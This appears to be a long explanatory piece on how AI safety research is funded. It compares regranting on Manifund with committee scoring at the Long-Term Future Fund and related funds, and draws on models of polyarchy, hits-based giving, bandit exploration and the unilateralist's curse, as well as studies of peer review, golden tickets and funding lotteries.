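For 2026, Manifund set a target of $5 million. It proposed budgets of $200,000 each for 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each for 20 more, which would leave about $1 million for top-ups and other uses. It also wants staff at AI companies to pay for part of their own budgets, now that many of them can sell shares. It says its best regrantors have often worked at these companies and had good judgment but little spare cash.

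Manifund also lets people with at least $50,000 to donate in 2026 join as entirely self-funded regrantors. It acts as the intermediary charity and handles the agreements and transfers. This helps because many of the grants it favours go to individuals or new groups without charitable status, and donors cannot easily pay such recipients from a donor-advised fund (an account reserved for charity).

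A donor who disapproves of an ordinary regrantor's choices can decline to renew the budget, but nobody can do that to a researcher who is spending their own money. Self-funding therefore gives more protection to both unusual tastes and bad judgment.

### Posting a proposal for anyone to fund

Priya can post her proposal on Manifund without knowing a regrantor. Regrantors and other donors can then comment on it and help fund it. In principle, this solves regranting's most obvious problem, which is that a regrantor's contacts limit who gets considered.

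In practice, a known name still helps. When the research group Timaeus posted its first proposal, Hubinger funded it, and two other regrantors, Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd, added money because he had backed it. Some proposals also appear because a regrantor has asked for them, so the funding decision is already partly made when the public page goes up. Nanda gave $200,000 to Forethought, which studies how society might handle superintelligent AI, and began his public explanation with "I asked Forethought to apply".

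When funders publish their reasons for a grant, later funders can use them in their own research. Manifund thinks that early public comments by Hubinger and Kidd probably helped Timaeus raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Nanda gave $8,000 towards Gavin Leech's 2024 review of AI safety research. A Manifund staff member then mentioned the project in a forum post, and Coefficient Giving paid for the rest. Both accounts come from Manifund, but they show how a small grant can introduce a project to much larger funders.

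Publicity can also bring in new donors. Austin (2023) reported in *Manifund* that in the programme's first week, its proposals reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News and attracted seven new small donors. However, a public endorsement can make support look broader than it is. If three people give money because they trust the first donor, the project has four donors, but only one of them judged it independently.

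Openness has drawbacks for applicants too. Anyone can see when a proposal attracts no money, and some people cannot describe their work publicly. At launch, Manifund advised anyone with a sensitive proposal to apply elsewhere. When a commenter suggested keeping some details private, such as a grantee's medical expenses, Manifund's founder replied that in an ideal world almost no information would be private.

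Other funders chose more privacy. The FTX Future Fund did not publish its list of regrantors, which spared them a flood of requests but made it hard for applicants to find the right person to ask. The Long-Term Future Fund stopped requiring grantees to appear in public reports. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, its former chair said this probably gave the fund access to better grant opportunities, but accepted that the community learned less from the fund as a result.

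### How the Long-Term Future Fund scored applications

The Long-Term Future Fund also took open applications, but its managers combined their opinions. They assigned each application to one manager, the principal investigator, who studied it and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. The threshold ranged from 2.0 to 2.5 in earlier years and rose to 2.9 in 2023, when money was short.

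Suppose Priya's investigator gives her a 4 after talking to her mentor, and two colleagues give her a 3 and a 1. Her average of 2.67 is high enough for funding in an earlier year but not in 2023. Her mentor, acting alone as a regrantor, could have funded her in either year. Averaging also allows one manager who strongly opposes a proposal to block it. If two managers score a proposal at +5 and a third at −5, the average is 1.67, below every threshold the fund used. One manager has described reducing this effect by offering to withdraw negative scores when colleagues felt strongly.

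Other managers did not have to vote, though, and by 2023 only one manager looked at most applications, according to the former chair, who often acted as a second reviewer. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth $9.1 million. Its managers generally worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week. The former chair described a shift from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine", and listed turning the fund into a set of independent regrantors as one possible reform.

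So an applicant like Priya could do well if her investigator liked the project and nobody else got involved. But a committee with too little time loses most of the benefit of discussion, and applicants still have to wait for its procedures. The median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) works in much the same way and has some of the same people. Its *Our grantmaking process* describes a principal investigator, scores from −5 to +5 and a likely threshold between 2.5 and 3. Reviewers with other expertise, particularly in charity law, then check each approved grant, and almost all pass. The fund also explicitly values what can be learned from a grant. Its team cites Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, which they first supported through the Long-Term Future Fund, partly to find out whether the format could work.

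The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) instead concentrates decisions in one person, JueYan Zhang, who runs it with money pooled from many donors. He started it in September 2023 and also makes speculation grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* reports that the fund has raised more than $30 million and committed more than 150 grants. About $4.6 million has gone to 46 projects through Manifund, an average of about $100,000 each.

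AISTOF aims to move quickly when opportunities come up. As of early 2025, it had no application form, and Zhang approached projects or they approached him, according to a draft by Manifold Markets (2025). He also makes loans and investments, including a $400,000 loan to the research lab Ink & Switch. Zhang's donors provide money but he chooses the projects, so counting the donors would overstate how many people are choosing.

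### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund closed it in August 2026, after more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives the reasons of the fund's lead, Caleb Parikh, who wrote that his colleagues might not share all of them. When the fund began, few others made AI safety grants. By 2026, several funders ran large programmes for technical research, policy and people changing careers, and Parikh and other managers thought they had more valuable things to do with their time. One of them, Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons.

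Parikh also said that many of the grants that excited him most were legally complicated, such as those to individuals, to companies or for work close to political advocacy. Some could have damaged the reputation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and over the years he found himself adjusting what he was willing to consider to suit the organisation. This influence on selection was separate from the voting rule.

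A fund's votes may not show every project it passed over. A project can fail because no manager wants to spend weeks getting it past the lawyers, and it may never receive a score. Parikh thought the Centre's caution was reasonable but said he no longer wanted to make the same trade-off. Most of the fund's grants had fitted comfortably within the Centre's limits.

About $3.7 million remained in the old fund. The managers kept control of roughly $2.8 million, to spend on existing applicants and through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million went to the new Transformative AI Fund. Lightcone Commons waived its fees on the money from the old fund because Habryka was involved in both. One commenter replied that grantmakers in the field would often be choosing among friends and former colleagues, which was a bigger worry than fees.

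The Transformative AI Fund takes over the old fund's speciality of small, early grants and accepts open applications all year. Its grants are typically $10,000 to $150,000, and it does not expect to make any above about $1 million. Its scope is narrower, covering biological and nuclear risks only where they overlap with AI. EA Funds gave it a new name and a full-time team. Parikh, who is advising it, thinks the old fund's record belonged to particular people and the new team should earn its own.

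Donors will need time to decide whether it has. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities, says in *Effective Altruism Funds* that it has not yet evaluated the new fund.

### Part-time judges or full-time staff?

Manifund's main argument for part-time judges is that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better spent than a professional's last $100,000. A professional with $10 million to spend should fund the best projects first, so the last $100,000 goes to a project barely worth funding. To do better, a researcher with a small budget needs to know of only one better project that the professional has missed.

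This is a good argument for giving many people small budgets but a weaker one for replacing professionals, because it compares one group's best grants with the other's worst. It also assumes that people who know of good projects will fund them. More than half of the FTX regrantors had made no grants by mid-June 2022, although most had had only about ten weeks to do so. At Manifund, Kidd and Austin Chen, who helps to run the platform, together made 68 of the 146 grants in the 2025 cycle.

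The strongest argument for regranting is that regrantors have private knowledge. Priya's mentor has seen how she works, which an application form can't fully convey. The FTX fund's experience also supports the claim that regrantors find projects staff would miss. But her mentor may overrate her, or want to keep a useful collaborator. A former Long-Term Future Fund manager, in a comment on the chair's reflections, said she had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision, especially after FTX collapsed. She suggested hiring managers with more time and less expertise, and giving them more training and support.

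Regrantors can pay within a week because one person decides and can ignore most applicants. Working part-time explains less of their speed than Manifund's comparison suggests, since the Long-Term Future Fund's managers were also part-time and took a median of 29 days. Full-time staff can also be fast. Coefficient approved its institute for mathematicians in 12 days.

The former chair of the Long-Term Future Fund thought that part-time work was a large part of its problem. Even conscientious managers struggled to fit applications around their main jobs, and nobody formally managed them. EA Funds now hopes that a full-time team can reply more quickly and reliably. It has not yet committed to a response time, but it has promised a first report with figures before the end of 2026. Manifund also saw the value of full-time work in 2023, when it wrote in its *OpenPhil Grant Application* that it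 wanted to hire an in-house grantmaker to evaluate grants and assess regrantors.

Parikh replies that reading more applications does not necessarily improve judgment. He thinks full-time grantmakers spend too little time building organisations or doing technical work to develop the deep knowledge needed to back overlooked or unfashionable ideas. For this reason, the Long-Term Future Fund mostly relied on people who did such work. If he is right, a full-time team may answer every applicant promptly but still reject the most unusual good projects.

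None of these programmes has published a comparison of part-time and full-time judges with similar applicants and budgets. The limited evidence suggests that each suits a different kind of applicant. Priya should probably ask her mentor or another regrantor who knows her work. Someone with an equally good idea but no connections has more reason to prefer full-time staff, because a researcher giving away a small budget in the evenings has no obligation to read a stranger's proposal.

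## Why might many judges explore more than one committee?

Every funder rejects some good projects and accepts some bad ones. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied how the balance between these mistakes depends on whose approval a project needs. They compared two extremes: a hierarchy, in which a junior judge and then a senior one must approve a project, and a polyarchy, in which either of two judges can approve it alone, even if the other has turned it down. Coefficient's process is a small hierarchy, since a grant typically needs one person to propose it and another to sign off. A researcher who can ask several regrantors faces something closer to a polyarchy.

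### A second chance or a second hurdle

Suppose every judge approves 60% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, and the judges make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 60% | 20% |
| Both must approve (hierarchy) | 36% | 4% |
| Either can approve (polyarchy) | 84% | 36% |

The polyarchy funds more good projects than the hierarchy, and many more bad ones. If half of all proposals are good, and a good project gains 1 while a bad one loses 1, the polyarchy still does better, earning 0.24 per proposal to the hierarchy's 0.16. But if the judges are more generous, approving 80% of good projects and 40% of bad ones, the two results swap. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, explains that giving rejected proposals a second chance is worth more than reviewing approved ones again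 when judges reject good projects more often than they approve bad ones.

Judges can also adjust to the system they work in. A judge in a polyarchy should be stricter than one in a hierarchy, because nobody will check an approval and other judges have already rejected some of the proposals. In the cases that Sah and Stiglitz solved with this adjustment, the polyarchy did better than the hierarchy when the judges' information was very noisy.

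Sah conjectures that hierarchies are especially bad at handling unfamiliar ideas. Experts find it harder to explain such ideas to one another and have few past cases to compare them with, so each judge may be very likely to reject even an excellent one. For example, almost every large office equipment company other than Xerox failed to see a market for photocopying. Two economics journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on pricing financial options, now a classic, before one of them changed its mind. Sah's examples are all ideas that turned out well, though, and nobody has counted the unfamiliar ideas that deserved to be rejected.

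Giving rejected proposals a second reading also takes time. If one proposal in ten is good, judges as accurate as those in the table approve 24% of what they read. A hierarchy sends only that 24% to another judge, while a polyarchy sends the other 76%, so it needs about 40% more reading. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, account for the resources spent on evaluation when they work out how large each kind of organisation should be. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, found that there is usually a better arrangement than a pure hierarchy or polyarchy. A funder therefore has reason to consider the rules in between, such as requiring two approvals out of five.

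### The chance of at least one yes

With more than two judges, the effect on unusual projects is large. If n judges decide independently and each would fund a project with probability p, all of them decline it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one funds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose 13 judges, as many as Manifund had regrantors in 2025, would each independently fund an odd project with probability 0.1. The chance that all 13 decline is 0.9¹³, or about 0.25, so the project has about a 75% chance of finding a funder. If it needed a majority of the same judges, its chance would be about one in 10,000.

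Adding judges helps stranger projects less. If each judge has a 1% chance of funding a project, 13 judges give it only a 12% chance. The formula also assumes that every judge considers the proposal. If each judge who reads a proposal has a 10% chance of funding it, but only three of the 13 read it, its chance of funding falls from 75% to 27%. The formula also assumes that judges decide independently. If all 13 always agreed, the project would have the same 10% chance as with one judge.

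This is true whether or not the project is good. A bad project that each judge would mistakenly fund with probability 0.1 also gets funded 75% of the time. To prefer this system to a committee, a funder needs a reason to think the good projects it adds are worth more than the bad ones cost.

### Hits-based giving

One reason is that a few projects may be worth far more than all the others. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, set out its policy of hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts that most grants will fail and expects a few large successes to make up for them. He would be equally happy with a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths and one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He was also open to work more than 90% likely to fail, if the possible success was large enough. One of his historical examples is Katharine McCormick, who by one account was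 the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill.

Sah's analysis of committees can show how valuable a successful project must be before one judge's approval is enough to fund it. His rule is to require the smallest number of approvals that makes a project's expected profit positive. Suppose there are five judges, each approving 60% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, and one proposal in ten is good.

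| Value of a good project, if a bad one loses 1 | Approvals needed out of five |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 20 | 2 |
| 60 | 1 |

Among projects that exactly one judge approves, 48 are bad for every one that is good. Funding a project on one judge's approval therefore makes sense only if a good project is worth more than 48 times what a bad one loses. Returns that large are plausible for some research, but a funder who relies on single approvals has to expect them. If the returns are smaller, requiring two or three approvals would be a better test.

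In the table, judges can only vote yes or no. A committee that averaged its members' estimates of value could do better. If one judge thought a project would return 100 times its cost and four thought it would return nothing, the average would be 20 times, and the project would easily win. But committees often use scores with a maximum, which hide the large differences in value that hits-based giving depends on. The Long-Term Future Fund's scale ran from −5 to +5, so a manager who thought a project was a hundred times better than a typical grant could give it only a 5.

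Karnofsky concluded that as few people as possible should make each decision. He thought a compromise among many people would probably be defensible but was unlikely to be extraordinarily good. Open Philanthropy therefore aimed to leave most decisions about each cause to the staff member who knew it best. This argument supports individual discretion, which a foundation can provide by trusting its own specialists. Regrantors add something only if there are more of them per subject, or if they see projects and hold opinions that the specialist does not.

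### Can hits-based giving excuse any failure?

If a funder expects nine grants in ten to fail, a string of failures seems to prove nothing. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Wildeford (2016) worried that hits-based giving could amount to "random giving" if grants were poorly selected. He also suspected that its famous successes might reflect survivorship bias, since people remember the bold bets that worked. Karnofsky had acknowledged this possibility in a footnote, but argued that his examples did not come from a huge pool of philanthropists.

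Wildeford proposed a test in which researchers would take the ten largest foundations from 1975 to 2000, estimate the value of their biggest successes and ask whether those successes alone justified everything the foundations had spent. He offered $1,500 for an answer and later raised the offer to $2,000. By August 2017 he had dropped the project because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that existed usually began after 2000.

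The objection is weaker against a funder who says in advance what would count as a hit and how often to expect one. If one grant in ten is a hit, a funder has a 12% chance of seeing none in 20 grants, but less than a 1% chance of seeing none in 44. Manifund's regrantors had made about 15 grants each by July 2026, which is too few to tell a poor regrantor from an unlucky one. But the programme's 331 grants are enough to test a claim about the whole group, once the work has had time to succeed.

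Coefficient Giving's *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* explains that Open Philanthropy began by asking whether a grant would do at least as much good per dollar as giving cash to people in extreme poverty. It later compared its grants in areas such as criminal justice reform, land use and scientific research with the charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. According to a summary on the article's forum page, those grants had produced fewer hits than expected, while the recommended charities had improved.

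A funder can be slow to act even when it has a benchmark. Nuño Sempere argues in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* that Open Philanthropy could have recognised sooner that criminal justice reform was an unpromising cause. It gave the cause $200 million between 2013 and 2021. AI safety funders have no comparable benchmark, so they can more easily explain away a failure.

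### Exploration pays only if failing work stops

A successful project is worth more if the funder can recognise it and keep funding it. Economists and statisticians study repeated choices like the funder's as bandit problems, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A player repeatedly chooses between machines with uncertain payouts and learns what a machine pays only by playing it.

Suppose a funder has ten periods and can support one research agenda in each. A safe agenda yields 1 per period. A new agenda has a 5% chance of yielding 10 per period and otherwise yields nothing. Funding it for one period reveals whether it works. If it does, the funder keeps it, for a total of 100 over the ten periods. If it fails, the funder switches to the safe agenda, for a total of 9 over the remaining nine. The expected total from trying the new agenda first is therefore 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 9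 = 13.55.

| Policy | Expected total yield |
|---|---|
| Never explore | 10 |
| Explore, and stop every failure | 13.55 |
| Explore, and stop half of the failures | 9.3 |
| Explore, and never stop | 5 |

A funder who explores but stops only half of the failures does worse than one who never explores. To do better, the funder has to stop at least 59% of failures after one period. Stopping failures late also reduces the yield. If the funder stops every failure, but only after four periods, the expected yield is 10.7. After five periods it is 9.75, which is worse than never exploring.

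Stopping too readily does less harm in this example. If the funder stops every failure but also mistakes half of the successes for failures, the yield is still 11.5, because successes are rare and most of the money at risk is in projects that do not work. Stopping too readily would do more harm if good projects often took several periods to show results.

Whether exploring is worthwhile also depends on how much time is left. With two periods, exploring yields an expected 1.95 and the safe agenda yields 2. With three periods, exploring is better, at 3.4 against 3. A funder who expects transformative AI within a few years should therefore consider how quickly a project can show whether it works. A project that can do so in six months may be worth trying even if one that needs three years is not.

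A patient committee can do this arithmetic too, and would accept the new agenda. A committee that looks only at the next period will reject it, because the expected yield is 0.5 instead of 1. Many judges can reach the same result as the patient committee without being patient, provided they disagree. A judge who thinks the new agenda has a 20% chance of success expects it to yield 2 in the first period, and will fund it for that reason alone. The judge may be wrong about the odds, but everyone still learns whether the agenda works.

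### Dividing people among rival approaches

The bandit funder backs one agenda at a time, but a research field can pursue several at once. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that when methods compete, some of a community's scientists should often work on the less promising one, even if everyone agrees which one that is.

Splitting researchers between methods can work better than putting them all on the most promising one, because each additional person on a project usually adds less than the one before. Suppose ten researchers are trying to solve a problem. If n of them use method A, it succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ). If n use method B, the probability is half that, or 0.4 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ). If all ten use A, the chance of solving the problem is about 80%. If six use A and four use B, and the methods succeed or fail independently, the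 chance rises to about 87%.

Researchers who each choose the method most likely to work would all choose A. Kitcher argued that a desire for personal credit can spread them out. Suppose everyone who worked on a successful method gets an equal share of the credit. With ten people on A, each can expect about 0.08 of the credit, while a lone researcher on B can expect 0.2. People move to B until seven are on A and three on B, which gives a success rate within 0.2 percentage points of the best possible. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens extended this argument to the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. He argued that the custom helps to divide scientists efficiently among methods, because a second discovery of the same thing adds little.

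Funders can compete for credit in a similar way. When Manifund publicises the value of its regrantors' early stake in Timaeus, it encourages other regrantors to look for groups that nobody else has backed. But Kitcher's argument does not show that a field needs many funders. A single foundation could calculate the best division and pay for both methods, and the S-process's downward-sloping curves encourage recommenders to think this way. The case for several funders is stronger if no single group knows how promising each method is, or if a group tends to put all its money into its favourite.

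### When the most optimistic judge decides

A funder can tolerate many failed grants if each wastes only its own budget, but some grants could do wider harm, for example by paying for the publication of a dangerous method. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why it is risky to let any one of several people take such a step. Even if they all want the best for everyone, the person who acts is the one with the highest estimate of the step's value, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. This error grows with the number of people.

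In this model, each judge's estimate equals the project's true value plus a random error drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If a project's true value is −1, nobody should fund it, but one judge acting alone would do so 16% of the time. With four judges who can each act alone, the chance that at least one funds it is about 50%, and with 13 it is 89%. The same formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, gives both these figures and the odd project's chance of finding a funder.

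A cautious judge can reduce the problem without talking to anyone, by asking before acting what the project is probably worth if everyone else has looked at it and declined. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high a judge's estimate should be before the judge acts, assuming the true values of projects vary about as much as the judges' errors. A single judge should act on any estimate above zero. If two people could act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, above 1. To apply this, a judge needs a rough idea of how many others could fund the same project, which is easier to get on a public platform than in private.

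The other remedies are to share information within the group or to agree on who decides, for example by majority vote. Voting on every grant would bring back the committee and most of its caution. A funder can limit that caution by requiring agreement only where a grant might do wider harm. The FTX Future Fund did something close to this. Its regrantors chose the projects, and its staff screened each one for possible harm.

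The earlier table of approvals supports this division. One approval out of five was enough when a good project gained 60 times as much as a bad one lost. If the bad project could also do harm, so that it lost 60 instead of 1, the gain and loss would be equal, and a project would need four approvals out of five.

Vetoes create the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic judge decides. If each of five reviewers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a good project, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block it. A screening rule should therefore list the harms that justify a veto, or reviewers will also use it to block projects they merely dislike.

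Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their advice, because mavericks who defied their contemporaries began much of what people now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, cites this concession to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who did damage, and that acting alone could have been useful in the past because other pressures made people too deferential. This leaves open whether funders are currently too cautious or too bold, and the answer could differ between a $10,000 literature review and a public campaign.

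### What the theory takes for granted

The formula for the chance of at least one yes assumes that judges decide independently. If judges often reject the same project for the same reason, 13 regrantors may give an unusual applicant little more chance than three or four would.

Many judges also need a varied pool of proposals. In the bandit example, a funder who tries one new agenda and returns to the safe one if it fails has an expected yield of 13.55. If another, unrelated agenda with the same 5% chance is available after each failure, the funder can keep trying until two periods remain, which raises the expected yield to 24.1. If the next proposal is a copy of the one that just failed, the extra attempts are worthless. Sah points out that the approval system can also shape the pool over time, because inventors who expect rejection will stop developing unfamiliar ideas. A more open system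 might therefore attract better unusual proposals, but also more bad ones.

Finally, funders have to stop failed projects, which is harder if those projects can apply to many independent funders in turn. Suppose 13 funders each have a 10% chance of keeping a failed project going to the end. Only 25% of failures would then stop, and the bandit example's yield would fall to about 7.2, below the yield of 10 from never exploring.

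## What has research on science funding found about distributed review and lotteries?

Sah conjectured that layers of approval especially disadvantage unfamiliar ideas. Researchers who study science funding have tested versions of this conjecture on real proposals, mostly in medicine. They have fairly good evidence that expert reviewers give lower scores to the most novel proposals, but much weaker evidence that popular remedies, such as letting one reviewer overrule the others or drawing winners at random, lead to more novel research.

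### Do expert reviewers penalise novelty?

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports the best experiment on this question. The researchers redesigned a grant competition at an American medical school that attracted 150 short proposals for research on endocrine-related disease. They recruited 142 evaluators from the school's faculty, including specialists in the disease and people from unrelated fields, and randomly assigned each one 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10. Evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

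The researchers measured novelty using the standard keywords that librarians assign to medical papers. A proposal was more novel if a larger share of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in earlier papers. Slightly novel proposals scored better than entirely familiar ones, but the most novel fifth scored worse. An earlier version of the work, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), estimated that one standard deviation more novelty lowered a proposal's rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150.

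The random assignment does not show whether this penalty was a mistake. Nobody can randomly vary a proposal's novelty while leaving the rest of it unchanged, so Boudreau and colleagues had to control for differences such as the applicant's publications and citations, which they could do for only 689 of their 2,130 scores. They also could not rule out that very novel proposals were worse on average.

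Their other main result, which relies on the random assignment, is that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own research. The closest and most distant evaluators differed by about one point out of ten. The researchers think this is because specialists notice more flaws. If only the closest experts had done the ranking, the average proposal would have moved by more than 30 places. A regrantor who knows a subject well may therefore judge a stranger's proposal more harshly than an outsider would. However, regrantors often know the applicant too, and these evaluators did not.

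Judges can also admire a bold idea without funding it. Krieger and Nanda (2021), in *Are Transformational Ideas Harder to Fund?*, studied an internal competition at one of the world's largest drug companies, in which 12 teams pitched unusual projects. Employees watching online scored each project on five qualities, including potential to transform the field, feasibility and how soon it could produce a prototype. They then divided an imaginary $100 among the four projects in their session.

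The company had told employees to give transformational potential the most weight. But when employees divided the money, they favored projects that were decent in every respect over brilliant but hard-to-carry-out projects with the same overall score. An employee who gave a project 5 out of 5 for transformational potential and 1 for its timescale gave it about $9.50 less than their own scores implied, when the average share was $25.

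Only 61 people completed this step. Krieger and Nanda also had no data on how the projects turned out, so the employees' caution may have been wise. Each employee was cautious while acting alone with a personal budget, as a regrantor does. Adding more judges will not remove this kind of caution unless some of the new ones are more willing to take risks.

Records from public funders mostly suggest that competitive funding disfavours novel research. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), which summarises several analyses, reports that applicants to the European Research Council with a record of risky research won funding less often than other applicants, and that novel scientists got lower ratings from a Swiss programme. In Japan, projects with competitive grants produced more novel work on average than those with internal funding, but only for high-status scientists. Among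 low-status scientists, competitive grants were associated with less novel work.

The largest of these analyses, Azoulay and Greenblatt's *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (2025), used more than 100,000 grant cycles at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to examine which grants the agency renewed. According to Wang's summary in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026), renewal panels appear to penalise investigators who change direction. None of these analyses was an experiment, so applicants with unusual ideas may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

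### What an average score hides

Averaging reviewers' scores can eliminate proposals that divide them, and the NIH ranks proposals largely by average score. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked 313 scientists who had held NIH grants to rank projects for funding, four at a time. The scientists saw summaries of real projects alongside randomly assigned scores from 30 imaginary reviewers.

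The scientists cared most about a project's average score. A one-standard-deviation rise in that score made them 18 percentage points more likely to choose the project, from a base of 33%. When two projects had the same average, they preferred the one that divided reviewers more, and a one-standard-deviation rise in the variance of the scores added 1.8 percentage points. This preference was stronger among scientists whose own research was close to the project.

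Carson and colleagues then applied these preferences to several sets of review scores. Replacing the plain average with the whole group's preferences would change about 5% of funding decisions, and replacing it with the closest experts' preferences would change about 10%, so averaging departs only slightly from what these scientists want.

A separate group of 250 scientists assembled a portfolio of four projects and then had to adjust it. They tended to cut projects that had divided reviewers when their budget shrank, but did not noticeably add such projects when it grew. If AI safety funders behave the same way, the expected growth in their budgets will not by itself lead them to fund many more divisive proposals.

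Only 9.2% of the scientists whom Carson and colleagues contacted completed the experiments, and those who did only stated preferences, which can't be checked against research results. Disagreement among reviewers is a poor sign of novelty. Wang cites a study of 49 journals in which reviewers disagreed about as often over conventional papers as over novel ones. It is also unclear whether divisive work turns out better. An analysis of 227 funded grants found no link between disagreement and later citations, but an analysis of papers submitted to a computer science conference found a positive link.

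### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in its Villum Experiment programme one ticket per round since 2017. *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025) reports that the programme's applicants and reviewers do not know one another's identities, that applications follow a standard format and that reviewers do not confer.

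Golden tickets could often change which proposals get funded. In one set of Swiss applications that Wang cites, 53 of the 239 unfunded proposals (22%) had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding boundary. It is harder to tell whether those reviewers were right.

The evidence from Villum is mostly about how researchers experience the programme. Kjær and Høg (2023), in *Fun and less fun funding*, interviewed 24 recipients, who found the programme's conditions less intrusive than those of ordinary grants and the research more fun. This suggests that the programme as a whole encourages people to try things. The study does not separate the effect of the golden ticket from the effects of anonymity and looser conditions, or compare the funded proposals with rejected ones.

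Wang tested the idea behind golden tickets on papers instead. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine learning conference, publishes individual reviewers' scores even for rejected submissions. Wang took 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024 and compared several lottery rules for filling a few hypothetical extra places at the conference. He measured success by each paper's citation percentile within its year.

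The table gives the results when the extra places equal 10% of the papers accepted that year.

| Rule for choosing rejected papers | Gain over a lottery (percentile points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Strongest lone supporter | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

To find papers with a lone supporter, Wang measured the gap between each paper's two highest scores, adjusted for its average score and number of reviewers. Papers chosen this way did no better than a lottery and 7.75 points worse than those with the highest averages. He also compared papers from the same year with the same average and number of reviewers. For example, scores of 8, 4 and 3 have the same average as three 5s, but only the first paper might have a reviewer who wanted to accept it. Across 698 such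 pairs, having a supportive reviewer made almost no difference to citations.

Choosing papers by their highest single score worked almost as well as choosing by the average, which is more encouraging for regranting, where the keenest judge decides. But the highest score stopped being useful once Wang removed the part of it that the average could predict. A very high score was useful mainly because the other reviewers tended to like the same papers. On this evidence, a funder loses little by following the most enthusiastic judge, but gains nothing on average by looking for projects that only one judge likes.

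This evidence seriously challenges the case for lone champions, but it has several gaps. Wang could trace citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers. Conference reviewers were scoring finished work, so they had less use for private knowledge of what a researcher might do next. A reviewer with one golden ticket may also use it because of something the scores didn't reflect. Most importantly, Wang compared average citations, and a selection rule could find more of the rare hits without improving the average.

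Some American science agencies give individual officials more discretion than a golden ticket does. The National Science Foundation has let its officers make small exploratory grants, and programme directors at ARPA-E, a US agency for energy research, choose projects without a panel. According to Wang's account of research on ARPA-E, the directors favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about or called creative, and this did not significantly worsen the projects' short-term performance. This evidence is more encouraging for regranting because it comes from real grants made at officials' discretion. However, the directors also used reviewers' opinions, and the research did not compare their choices with what another selection rule would have funded with the same money.

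More direct evidence may be coming. The National Science Foundation's budget request for 2027 proposes trials of golden tickets.

### Why funders draw lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers first decide which proposals are good enough, and the funder then picks some or all of the winners at random. One reason to do this is that panels struggle to distinguish between proposals near the funding line. Wang cites a reanalysis of 2,705 Australian applications, which estimated that 59% of the 620 funded proposals would have lost at least some of the time with different reviewers.

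Panels' rankings have also been poor guides to which funded projects do best. Researchers examined 6,873 grants made over 30 years by the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute. Given one grant that had produced a highly cited paper and one that had not, the panel had ranked the more successful grant higher only about 52% of the time. This test covers only funded proposals, so it understates how well panels can spot bad ones. A temporary budget increase also let the institute fund 165 grants just below its usual cutoff. Their citation impact per dollar was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants above the cutoff.

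*Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) describes how the foundation uses a statistical model to estimate a range of plausible ranks for each proposal. If the funding line falls inside the range, the proposal can go into a draw. Proposals clearly above the line are funded, and those clearly below it are rejected. Because lotteries are controversial, the foundation began with narrow ranges, which send fewer proposals to the draw. It also tells applicants in advance that it may choose at random.

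### Who wins, what it costs and whether it seems fair

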